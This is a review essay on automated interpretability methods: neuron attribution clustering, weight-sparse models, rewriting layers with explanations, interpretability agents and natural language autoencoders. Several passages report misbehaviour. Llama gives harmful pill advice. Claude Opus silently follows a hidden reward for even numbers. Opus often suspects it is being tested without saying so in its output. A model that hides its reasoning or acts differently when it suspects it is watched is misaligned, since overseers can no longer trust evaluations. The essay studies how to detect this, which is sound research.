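They object that top-activating texts and promoted tokens describe a neuron only around the token where it is active. In a random sample of neurons, the eight preceding tokens were enough to account for the activations only in the first three layers. ADAG therefore gives each neuron an attribution profile, made up of an input part, which is how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron's activation, and an output part, which is how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token.

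Two neurons belong together if both parts of their profiles are similar. If *I* is the similarity of the input parts and *O* that of the output parts, with negative values set to zero, then:

similarity = 2*IO* / (*I* + *O*)

Suppose two neurons both depend on the word "Dallas" (*I* = 0.9) but promote different answers (*O* = 0.1). Their similarity is 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.5. If one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, *O* and the similarity are both zero. This matters because steering a group whose members have opposite effects would achieve little. With 16 groups, 0.1% of the pairs within a group had opposite effects on every output, compared with 14.4% for a standard clustering method.

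Language models then write up to 20 descriptions of each of the two parts of a group's average profile, and the program keeps the description from which a simulator best predicts that part. Another model condenses the two chosen descriptions into a short name. On groups that people had already made for the Dallas question, the automatic descriptions of inputs scored 0.77 and an expert's scored 0.78. For outputs, the automatic descriptions scored 0.81 and the expert's 0.65. The expert did not have 20 attempts, so the difference for outputs may overstate the program's advantage. Unlike OpenAI's explanations, these descriptions cover what a group does as well as what activates it.

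Arora and colleagues then used ADAG to sort the neurons for all the capital questions into 64 groups and removed the groups one at a time. For the Dallas question, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Without the group "capital city first token", it gave "Texas" 93.4%. Without "Dallas Texas", "Austin" fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. One would expect these effects from the groups' names, and no person had chosen the neurons.

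But most of the groups had little effect. Of the 25 for which the paper reports results on this question, 22 left "Austin" at between 94% and 99%. Many had names like "Iowa Cedar Rapids" or "Hawaii Hilo", which have no obvious place in an account of how the model gets from Dallas to Austin. The paper also gives some groups more than one name. One is called "western state capitals" in one table and "Montana capitals" in another, and a second is called both "not[factual city answers]" and "not[Phoenix Arizona]".

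Some groups' names suggested the wrong effect of removing them. On a question whose right answer is Atlanta, the model preferred "Georgia". Removing the group "state name bias" corrected the mistake, as expected from its name. Removing "not[direct capital answers]" should also have helped, because the name implies that the group suppresses right answers. Instead, "Atlanta" fell to 15.9%, about half the 33.6% it had when the researchers removed a group about Jacksonville, Florida.

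The same problem is more serious in their practical example. In a prompt found in earlier research, an impatient user has five leftover pills, and Llama sometimes tells the user to take all five at once. ADAG traced more than 150 variants of this prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. The researchers then steered the groups on the original prompt, generated 50 replies for each setting and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge them. Without steering, 28% of the replies gave harmful advice.

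| Group | Harmful replies with the group removed | Harmful replies with the group doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first group is a success. It has only 13 neurons, responds to the word "pills", and does roughly what its name suggests, although a fifth of the replies were incoherent without it. The second responds to the word "ridiculous" in the user's complaint about earlier advice. Its name does not indicate how dangerous the group is.

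The last two names are misleading. Removing "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful advice, although the name implies that this would make it more common. Removing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled harmful advice, when the name implies a reduction. With 50 replies per setting, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Both names fit the correlations across the prompt variants, because harmful replies were rarer where the "safety deflection" group contributed more and somewhat more common where the "unsafe advice" group did. The steering results did not match these correlations, and someone who had relied on the names to make the model safer would have strengthened the wrong group.

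### What the graph leaves out

Step 2 freezes the attention weights, so an attribution graph can show that information about Dallas reached the last token, but not why an attention head gave weight to "Dallas". For some questions, this is the most interesting part of the computation. For example, if a prompt mentions two cities and asks about one of them, the model chooses the right city largely through attention.

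Neo and colleagues had already used GPT-4 to explain attention heads in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024). A head's output is hard to interpret by itself, so they looked at its effect on next-token neurons, whose output weights match the embedding of a particular token. If the head's output has a large product with the input weights of a neuron for "go", the head is activating that neuron and so helping to predict "go". They used GPT-4 to describe the difference between prompts on which a head strongly activates such a neuron and prompts on which it does not, much as OpenAI had used it to explain neurons. They applied the method to several models, including the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 Large.

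An explanation of this kind combines a label with part of a role, because it describes the contexts in which a head promotes a certain token. It does not describe how the head selects the earlier tokens it takes information from, and it can only describe heads that work through next-token neurons. Arora and colleagues suggest adding attributions for attention weights to ADAG's profiles, but they have not done so for neurons.

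Every graph also leaves part of the computation unexplained. In graphs of transcoder latents, this part includes the reconstruction error, which the open-source program *circuit-tracer* shows as separate error nodes. Graphs of neurons need no error nodes, but they omit every neuron below the threshold. A thousand omitted neurons that each contributed 0.1% of *m* could together matter a great deal. Arora and colleagues also removed 12 neurons by hand because these were active in every task and at many positions. Their activity is not specific to any one task, but the model may still need them.

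The estimates hold only for the prompt being traced, because the frozen values come from it. A large change to a neuron could shift the attention weights, and the graph would not predict the result. Tracing many prompts, as ADAG does, shows which groups recur, but the average description may be wrong for a particular prompt, as it seems to have been for Atlanta.

Finally, a circuit with too many neurons to read has even more edges. In their grammar experiments, which used sentences of a few words, Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 most important neurons and needed about 100,000 edges to preserve just over 80% of the model's preference for the right verb. Diagrams that people can follow, with half a dozen groups and a few arrows, summarize a small part of such a graph, and a different selection might have given a different summary.

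### Training models with smaller circuits

Another way to get readable circuits is to change the model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers while forcing most weights to be zero. A neuron in an ordinary model takes input from every entry of the residual stream. If all but ten of a neuron's input weights are zero, a person has only ten input connections to examine.

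For a set of simple tasks, the smallest circuits that performed acceptably were about 16 times smaller in these models than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The researchers could make circuits as accurate as they liked by including more connections. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely impaired the model's performance, so the tasks depended on that circuit.

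A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tries to explain single weights instead of neurons. In weight-sparse models, a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights seemed to have their own explanations, which was not true of ordinary models such as the 70-million-parameter Pythia. Neuron labels leave out the connections, so if each connection has a clear function, joining the parts into a mechanism should be much easier.

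However, this explains a model trained to be understandable, while OpenAI hoped to understand the models people actually use. To try to link the two, Gao and colleagues train a weight-sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, together with "bridges", linear maps that translate the activations of one model into those of the other at each layer. They also train for good text predictions when some layers come from one model and some from the other. If the translation is accurate enough, a circuit in the sparse model might also describe the ordinary one. To test this, one would have to change a part of the circuit in the sparse model, translate the change, and check that the ordinary model's output changes in the same way. Good predictions alone would not be enough evidence, because the two models could compute them differently.

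## Replacing part of a model by its explanations

If an explanation describes a unit well enough, a program should be able to predict the unit's activation from the explanation and run the model with the prediction in place of the real value. OpenAI's ablation score did this for one neuron at a time. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) proposed a version for SAE latents in which the explanations were patterns of tokens with wildcards. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) used English sentences and replaced thousands of units at once.

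### One layer in 32,768 sentences

The subject model was Pythia 160M. The experiment had five steps:

1. Paulo and Belrose trained a transcoder to imitate the model's sixth MLP block. It has 32,768 latents, and at each token only the 32 with the highest activations stay active.
2. A language model wrote a one-sentence explanation of each latent from texts that activate it.
3. Llama 3 8B read a new text and one explanation, and rated from 0 to 9 how well the last token fitted. The prediction was a weighted average, as in OpenAI's procedure. Llama repeated this for every latent.
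4. A program adjusted the predictions by quantile normalisation and kept the 32 highest.
5. The transcoder turned these into an output for the block, and the rest of Pythia ran as usual.

If *x* is the block's input, the transcoder computes:

*f*(*x*) = *W*₂ TopK(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁) + *W*_skip *x* + *b*₂

The explanations replaced only the TopK term, which determines which latents are active and how strongly. The experiment kept the original *W*₂, which determines what each latent adds to the residual stream, so like the ablation score, it tests only labels. It also kept the *W*_skip term, an unexplained direct linear path from input to output that makes the imitation more accurate.

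Quantile normalisation was necessary because Llama predicted high activations far too often, by several orders of magnitude. For each latent, the program replaced a prediction *s* with the real activation of the same rank:

normalised prediction = *F*_real⁻¹(*F*_pred(*s*))

Here *F*_pred(*s*) is the share of Llama's predictions for the latent that are at or below *s*, and *F*_real⁻¹ gives the value that has the same share of the latent's real activations at or below it. Suppose a latent is active on one token in 1,000, but 2,000 of Llama's 10,000 predictions for it are well above zero. After normalisation, only the ten highest stay above zero, and they take typical values of the latent's real activations. This corrects how often the latent is predicted to be active, but not on which tokens. It also adds information about how rare the latent is, which the explanation does not contain.

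Paulo and Belrose measured the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. On their 10,000 texts, the intact model's average loss was 3.19, which corresponds to a probability of about 4%. They compared the rewritten model with copies of Pythia saved earlier in training, but the comparison is rough because the loss on these texts did not fall steadily during training.

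| Change to the sixth MLP block | Share of training after which Pythia had a similar loss |
|---|---|
| Transcoder with its real activations | 25% |
| Transcoder with all activations predicted from explanations | 10–15% |
| Output set to zero | About the same as with predicted activations |
| Predicted activations without quantile normalisation | Hardly any |

Predicting all the latents from their explanations was about as harmful as deleting the block's output. When Paulo and Belrose replaced only the latents with the best detection scores, the result was at most slightly better than zeroing, and when they replaced randomly chosen latents, it was worse. Predictions can do more harm than zeroing because a wrongly active latent adds misleading information, whereas a missing one only removes information.

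The zeroing baseline is slightly ambiguous. Paulo and Belrose describe it both as setting the block's output to zero and as predicting that every latent is inactive, which would leave the skip term in place. If the baseline removed the skip term too, some of the performance attributed to the explanations came from that term.

They found much the same with an SAE on the residual stream, using 1,000 texts. Gao and colleagues point out that zeroing the residual stream is usually a very weak baseline because it erases the earlier layers' output. Their SAE with 16 million latents recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's performance on a scale where zeroing counts as 0%. Yet with the SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

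The comparison with zeroing also depends on the normalisation. An average latent is active on one token in 1,024, so only about ten of its 10,000 predictions determine the cut-off between active and inactive. With only 1,000 predictions per latent, the results were much worse. When Paulo and Belrose instead matched the predictions to the real activations on the test texts themselves, the rewritten model did better than zeroing. But this matching reveals which latents are never active on those texts, and those latents stay at zero whatever Llama predicts. They expect that 100,000 predictions per latent would beat zeroing without this matching. They could not check, because even 10,000 per latent had required about 328 million predictions in total.

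### The arithmetic of specificity

Paulo and Belrose attribute the failure mainly to low specificity, meaning that the explanations too often predicted activity where there was none. With *N* latents, of which *k* are really active, the expected number that a simulator wrongly switches on is:

false activations = (*N* − *k*) × (1 − specificity)

Here *N* is 32,768 and *k* is 32. The last column of the table assumes that the simulator also finds all 32 latents that are really active.

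| Specificity | Latents wrongly switched on | Share of switched-on latents that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6,547 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 327 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 33 | 49% |
| 99.99% | 3 | 91% |

The explanations had an average specificity of around 80%. Keeping only the 32 highest predictions limits the number of errors but does not pick out the right latents. If the false activations were as strong as the real ones, the top 32 would include about three correct latents at a specificity of 99%, and usually none at 80%. Quantile normalisation raises specificity by setting most of the false activations to zero, but it also removes many correct activations, which lowers sensitivity.

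Testing one explanation at a time would hardly reveal the problem. On 100 texts where the latent is inactive, an explanation with 99% specificity makes one mistake on average, and there is a 37% chance that it makes none. Establishing with 95% confidence that specificity is at least 99.9% would require about 3,000 such texts without a mistake. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) gives an example of an explanation with a perfect score, which begins "The verb 'search' or its variants". But the latent is inactive on the word "Search" in one of the paper's own texts, a list of book titles.

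Testing explanations on inactive texts that resemble the active ones, as *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) does, can reveal such errors with fewer texts. This test is harder, but it measures the error rate on lookalikes, and the requirement in the table is for ordinary text. Larger dictionaries require higher specificity. With 16 million latents and 32 active, a specificity of 99.9% would still mean 16,000 false activations per token.

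### Weak simulators and vague sentences

The experiment used a small subject model and one layer, so larger models could give different results. Some of the error may also come from the simulator, Llama 3 8B. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) warns that simulation needs fairly large language models to produce meaningful results, and Llama 3 8B is not especially large. Repeating part of the experiment with a stronger simulator would help separate the simulator's errors from those of the explanations. Shuffling the explanations between latents would show how much their content contributed beyond the normalisation and the skip term.

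Some explanations are certainly too broad, though. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent that Neuronpedia labels as web development instructions. Texts written to fit this label did not activate the latent. A model trained to write better explanations identified it as specific to the programming language Dart, and texts about Dart activated it strongly. Paulo and Belrose suggest showing the explainer pairs of very similar latents, so that it has to state what distinguishes them. Longer explanations might also help, but the simulator can misapply each extra clause.

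Quirke and colleagues trained transcoders on SmolLM2-135M, another small open model, using latents that can only be on or off, so an explanation does not have to cover how strong the activation is. The average explanation score rose, but so did the loss when they put the transcoder into the model. Some latents became active on more than half of all tokens, with no recognisable pattern. When the researchers weighted the scores by how often each latent was active, ordinary transcoders did slightly better. They suspect that information previously stored in weak activations had moved into the very frequent latents.

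Leaving out the badly explained latents would not work either. Quirke and colleagues grouped latents by fuzzing score, with about the same total number of activations in each group, and ablated one group at a time. Removing almost any group raised the loss by a similar amount, though two groups with very high scores had larger effects.

### Programs in place of attention heads

No direct replication of the rewriting experiment seems to have appeared by October 2026. The closest successor, *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026), explains attention heads with programs instead of latents with sentences. The researchers showed Claude Sonnet 4 examples of where a head attends and had it write a Python function that predicts the head's attention weights from the text alone. They then replaced the head's real weights with the function's output while the model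 being studied ran. A program doesn't need a simulator to interpret it, so any error comes from the program itself.

They scored each program by its overlap with the real weights *A*, where *Â* are the predicted ones:

overlap = Σ min(*A*, *Â*) / Σ max(*A*, *Â*)

If a head gives 0.8 of its weight to the previous word and 0.2 to the first word, a program that puts all its weight on the previous word has an overlap of 0.8 / 1.2, or 0.67. Average overlaps were 69% for GPT-2 Small, 74% for TinyLlama-1.1B and 79% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, although an appendix gives only 61% and 67% for the first two. These figures use the best program for each head from a collection of 1,664, and for 96% of GPT-2's heads that program was written for another head. The collection cost about $150.

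Replacing the best-matched quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by as little as 16% on simple children's stories. Replacing only 5–10% of the heads with programs of the wrong kind raised it by more than 1,000%. Hayes and colleagues also replaced 30–40% of heads without significantly lowering scores on question-answering benchmarks.

This is a much better result than the one for MLP latents, but the heads replaced first were also the easiest to do without. Many of them attend mostly to the first token, and the researchers think they contribute little. In TinyLlama, deleting heads was no worse for perplexity than replacing them until about a quarter had been removed. On the benchmarks, deletion did about as well as replacement for the first half of GPT-2's heads. But in GPT-2 and the larger Llama model, replacing heads with programs always gave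 better perplexity than deleting them, so the programs captured something that those models use.

The task was also easier in two ways. A head's attention weights add up to 1 at each position, so errors cannot accumulate as they do over 32,768 separate latents. The programs describe only which positions a head attends to, and the model's own weights still determine what information the head moves from those positions. The programs still describe many heads poorly, with overlaps below 60%.

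### Whether understanding requires reconstruction

Replacing part of a model with its explanations exposes omissions, which no test of single explanations does. If someone claims to have described everything a layer computes, running the description in place of the layer shows how much is missing.

However, success would not prove that the description is right. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation and a model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where they also go through the same steps. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* relays a warning from the researcher Chris Olah that a transcoder may predict a block's output accurately using a different method, such as memorised shortcuts. One proposed remedy is to train the transcoder to match both the block's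 output and how that output responds to small changes in the block's input.

Text that allows a good reconstruction can still be a poor description. In *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, Hao trained one model to describe a small language model's entire computation in words, and another to reconstruct the result from that description. The reconstruction captured half of the variance, but only 20 of 100 explanations were both plausible in context and right about which tokens the language model had promoted or suppressed. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system whose text could be used to pick the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases. The system's developer did not take this as evidence that the descriptions were good.

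Understanding may not require reconstruction. According to *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026), philosophers recognise a kind of understanding that consists in grasping how the things in a domain are connected. It comes in degrees, and a person can have some of it without a full explanation. Someone who knows that a thermostat switches on the heating when a room gets cold understands something about it, even if they could not build a replacement.

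This is a reasonable defence of explanations that leave out exact activations. It is less convincing for explanations with a specificity of 80%, because these wrongly predict that a latent is active on a fifth of the tokens where it is inactive.

I think the answer depends on whether the person using the explanations can run the model. An attribution graph uses the model's real activations to leave out the thousands of inactive latents, so a reader needs explanations only to interpret the few that remain. An explanation may be useful in the graph even if it would cause thousands of false activations in a rewritten layer. But people have no real activations to rule out latents when they use explanations alone to predict the model's behaviour on texts nobody has run, or when they read through a list of explanations to check that a layer does nothing dangerous.

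## Explainers that run experiments or read activations directly

Most of the explainers described so far worked from a fixed set of texts and could not test an explanation before settling on it. Interpretability agents can, because they are language models that design and run experiments on another model. Researchers have also trained explainers that take the activation itself as input and describe it in words.

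### Agents that revise their explanations

In 2023, GPT-4 could revise its explanations using counterexamples, but only by following steps that OpenAI had fixed in advance. MAIA, which Tamar Rott Shaham, Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues built for image models in 2024, chooses its own steps. According to Atkinson and Feucht, GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, receives a question such as what neuron 42 activates for. GPT-4V can then look up the images that activate the neuron most, generate new images, edit them and log the results. If a neuron is active on photographs of dogs on grass, for example, MAIA could replace the grass with sand and check whether the activation falls. Human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions of artificial neurons with a known function to those of a single-step method, and slightly preferred them to descriptions by people. Atkinson and Feucht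 object that MAIA's main test, like OpenAI's, measures only how well a description predicts activations.

In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) applied a similar loop to SAE latents in Google's Gemma models. Their agent starts with an ordinary explanation, writes 12 texts that should activate the latent and 12 similar ones that should not, and records the latent's activations on them. It scores the explanation on seven measures, including detection and fuzzing, and rewrites it to improve the lowest score. One latent's original explanation was about expressions of knowledge in technical troubleshooting. The revised versions added that the text was in informal French, which was the main thing that activated the latent.

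After up to four revisions, a revised explanation ranked first for 64% of latents when the agent used GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are less impressive than they look, because up to four revisions are ranked against one original. If all five explanations were equally good and their scores varied independently, a revision would rank first 80% of the time. Revisions of one explanation tend to resemble each other, so the rate expected by chance is probably between 50% and 80%. The agent also revises explanations to improve the same measures used to rank them. I find the French example more convincing than these percentages.

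The agent can also search for latents on a given subject, which matters when a layer has tens of thousands of them. To find latents for Spanish, it compares each latent's activations on Spanish texts and on others, keeps those with a large and statistically significant difference, and has a language model discard the irrelevant ones. This last step keeps only 0.2% to 4% of the candidates. The remaining latents were much more active on the requested kind of text than on random text, for five language families, code, mathematics and harmful content. This method finds latents that encode a subject, but someone still has to test whether the model uses them.

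### Agents and circuits with known answers

To check an agent's account of a mechanism, researchers need a model whose mechanism they already know. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 small transformers that began as short programs. Software converted each program into transformer weights, and further training made the weights look more natural while keeping each step in its place. One program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". In its transformer, an MLP block in the first layer detects each "x", and an attention head in the second layer combines the results.

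Khan and colleagues' agent, HyVE, receives the list of components that matter and some inputs and outputs. For each component, it observes the activations, forms a hypothesis and tests it with ablations or interchange interventions. If the test refutes the hypothesis, it tries again, up to three times. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then each scored the agent's descriptions against reference descriptions based on the original programs, and the lower score counted. Both were also among the four models that ran the agent. The second and third columns of the table give the share of models whose overall task the agent described correctly, and the fourth gives the average score for descriptions of single components, where 1 is perfect. The last column is for a circuit in Llama 3 8B that adds three numbers.

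| Model used by the agent | Task correct | Task correct without the testing step | Component descriptions | Llama components correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 60% | 0.46 | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 65% | 0.58 | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 69% | 0.59 | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen-3-Coder 30B | 25% | 24% | 0.25 | Not tested |

Testing helped every agent, by 1 to 14 percentage points. With the three stronger models, the hypotheses almost always followed from the observations, and most failures came at later steps. For example, GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only 52% of its code ran without an error. On the Llama circuit, Gemini usually mistook a component whose output correlated with the answer for one that helped to produce it, even though it had the tools to tell them apart. Neuron explanations can similarly confuse what a neuron encodes with what the model uses.

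An agent can answer correctly without relying on experiments. On 31 of the small transformers, Khan and colleagues compared HyVE with Claude Code, a general coding agent, using the same underlying model. The two described the task equally well, but Claude Code ran an intervention in only 15 cases, and in four it never loaded the transformer and guessed from the examples.

Guessing is even easier when the circuit has already been published. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 explain the components of six circuits that people had already analysed. It averaged 14 tool calls per component, but matched the published explanations only about as well as the same model did when it answered immediately from one fixed batch of results. Without running any experiments, Claude could also list the attention heads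 that GPT-2 Small uses for prompts like "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", and their published roles.

To test how much the experiments mattered for this circuit, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with shuffled ones. Both systems did almost as well as before until more than 70% of the results were shuffled. The systems clearly used the evidence, but they didn't need a large part of it, either because they had memorized the answer or because they could still detect the pattern.

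The published answers are not always right either. Published work describes one attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but on 150 ordinary texts the head gave that token the most weight only 42% of the time. An agent that disagreed with the published description may therefore have been more accurate.

### Putting activations into words

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Researchers insert an activation in place of a word's embedding in the oracle's input and ask a question such as "What language is this text in?" They train the oracle on questions whose answers they can work out from the text that produced the activation.

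In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained such oracles at Anthropic and found that rewording a question could shift the oracles' scores by 10% in either direction. The oracles also gave confident, made-up answers. One, given an activation from a conversation about bypassing electronic locks, produced an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. A question can make this worse by suggesting an answer. For example, an oracle asked whether a model thinks its user is Russian can answer yes without using any information from the activation.

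Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, asked whether a model is better at explaining itself than another model is. They trained explainers to predict three things about a target model:

- which texts activate a given direction in its residual stream;
- whether and how an interchange intervention changes its output;
- whether and how its answer changes when part of the prompt is missing.

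The first is a label in the sense used for neurons. The second is closer to a role.

Li and colleagues found signs of an advantage for self-explanation on all three. For the first, the explainers learned from Neuronpedia's labels for SAE latents of the target model, Llama 3.1 8B. A language model then judged how closely their descriptions of new latents matched Neuronpedia's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows these scores, along with simulation scores on whole activations, which the explainers had not seen in training.

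| Explainer of Llama 3.1 8B | Match with labels of new latents | Simulation score on whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after aligning its activations with the target's | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without this training, best of five attempts | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Label of the most similar latent in the training data | 0.59 | 0.39 |

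Llama 3.1 8B explained its own whole activations much better than the far more capable 70B model did. But the closely related Llama 3 8B explained them just as well. The 70B model also improved greatly when Li and colleagues first trained a linear map from the target's activations to its own. The advantage therefore seems to come from having similar internal representations, and it need not involve anything like introspection. Even when Llama 3.1 8B explained "itself", the explainer was a copy that had been changed by training, while the target stayed fixed.

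Training an explainer on Neuronpedia's labels limits what it can achieve, because those labels are themselves automatic explanations. An explainer that reproduces them perfectly will also reproduce their mistakes. Intervention results are better training data in this respect because they come from the target model.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no labels. Like an SAE, it compresses an activation and then tries to rebuild it, but it compresses the activation into a passage of English. The passage describes the whole residual-stream vector at one token, so the method doesn't depend on single neurons having clear meanings.

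Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build an NLA from two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation *h* in place of a word's embedding and writes four or five short paragraphs, *z*. The second, the reconstructor, contains only the layers up to the one that *h* came from. It receives the text and outputs a vector, *ĥ*. Training tries to make the average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², the squared distance between the two vectors, as small as possible. To report the result, the researchers use the fraction of variance explained:

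FVE = 1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

Here *h̄* is the average activation. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than always answering with the average.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, because its output is a choice of words and the reconstruction error has no gradient with respect to that choice. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that led to better reconstructions.

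This objective does not require the text to make sense to a person. In some early runs without initial training on readable text, the output became garbled even as the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both parts on summaries of the text leading up to each activation, written by Claude Opus 4.5. They also penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from the style of these summaries. Training on the summaries alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

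### Tests and case studies

The descriptions became more informative as the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested them for five kinds of information they expected the activations to contain, and scores improved on all five, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification task, the score of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. The team also looked for a private code between the two parts. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French hardly lowered the FVE, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

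The researchers acknowledge that a language model with the original text would probably have done well on all five tasks. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used a harder test in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to name the native language of an essay's author, the age group of a blogger or the period of a book. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when given an NLA's descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. The activations therefore contained information that was missing from Qwen's direct answers.

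Several case studies in the Anthropic paper also change the model's behaviour. In one, Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into activations. When they added the difference between the two to the model's real activation, the couplet ended with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

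In another case, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt included a line of code that rewarded even ones. Opus usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and adding the resulting difference to the model's activations made odd answers more common. This is better evidence than the rhyme, because the edit did not contain the answer it produced. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

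In a third case, Opus reported the correct answer to a sum, 491, although a rigged tool had returned 492. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this. It showed that latents for numbers ending in 91 were active before the tool ran, and that the model attended more strongly to its earlier result than to the tool's.

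NLA descriptions also indicated that Opus suspected it was being tested in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 safety and capability evaluations. On seven of those 10, Opus's output never mentioned this suspicion. Steering Opus towards or away from the suspicion changed the descriptions as expected, and more realistic prompts generally made such descriptions less common. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use, but argue that these checks do not show it to be a belief about being tested, because a state that merely registered artificial-looking prompts would respond the same way.

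### Why false statements persist

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a substantial share of the statements in NLA descriptions are false, and that this share stayed roughly flat during training. They could check only statements about the input, by comparing them with the text. For one input about Korean historical records, the description named a chronicle that the input did not mention. Statements about the general subject were right more often than such details. A statement was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

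The training method for NLAs may explain why the errors persist. Deleting a true statement from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but deleting a false statement on the right subject did more harm than deleting an unrelated one. The name of the wrong Korean chronicle, for example, still moves the reconstruction towards Korean history, so training does little to remove it.

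Bazzani and Mossing reduced false statements by directly rewarding true ones, with a language model as judge. They had to limit this reward to a short phase at the end of training, because using it for longer made the descriptions vague. The judge could check only statements about the text, so a verbaliser might learn to stop inventing quotations without becoming any more accurate about what the model is planning. There is usually nothing to check statements about planning against.

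Training for longer can make the descriptions less useful. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, descriptions of activations from maths problems mentioned a suitable solution method less often as training went on, although the reconstructions kept improving. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a larger decline. When the NLAs started with plausible descriptions, the share of plausible ones fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. When they started with implausible descriptions, training raised the share only from 0.08% to 0.7%. The post does not call the implausible descriptions false, because an odd description could conceivably be right about the computation. If the result also holds for larger models, much of the plausibility of NLA descriptions comes from the summaries used at the start.

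### From contents to steps

Šekrst and Geld's main objection is that even a description without errors may identify an activation without explaining what it does. In an extreme case, the description could simply copy the model's input. The reconstructor could then run that input through its layers and recover the activation almost perfectly, but a reader would learn nothing about the computation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list this as a possible failure and observed a partial form of it, in which some descriptions quote the input. They also say that NLAs do not show how representations combine across layers or which algorithm the model follows.

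Bazzani and Mossing tested this limit with multiple-choice questions. In the first 30, a black square marked the right option, and in the last it marked a wrong one. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading square to see whether the answer changed. A language model then judged from the NLA's description whether the square had caused the mistake. Scores stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and none of Bazzani and Mossing's changes to the method clearly helped. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that NLAs and similar methods were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would alter a model's behaviour. The researchers suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

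One reply is that descriptions of successive layers can suggest the steps of a computation, even if no single description explains it. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, if descriptions mentioned Dallas in early layers, Texas in middle layers and Austin near the end, a researcher would have a specific hypothesis to test. This seems feasible, although researchers usually train an NLA on a single layer. Bazzani and Mossing's NLA for layer 24 of Qwen could also describe activations from earlier layers, and in some models trained to keep a secret word, it revealed the word more reliably from those layers than from layer 24. In the case of the rigged tool, the descriptions similarly suggested what had happened, and another method then supported that explanation.

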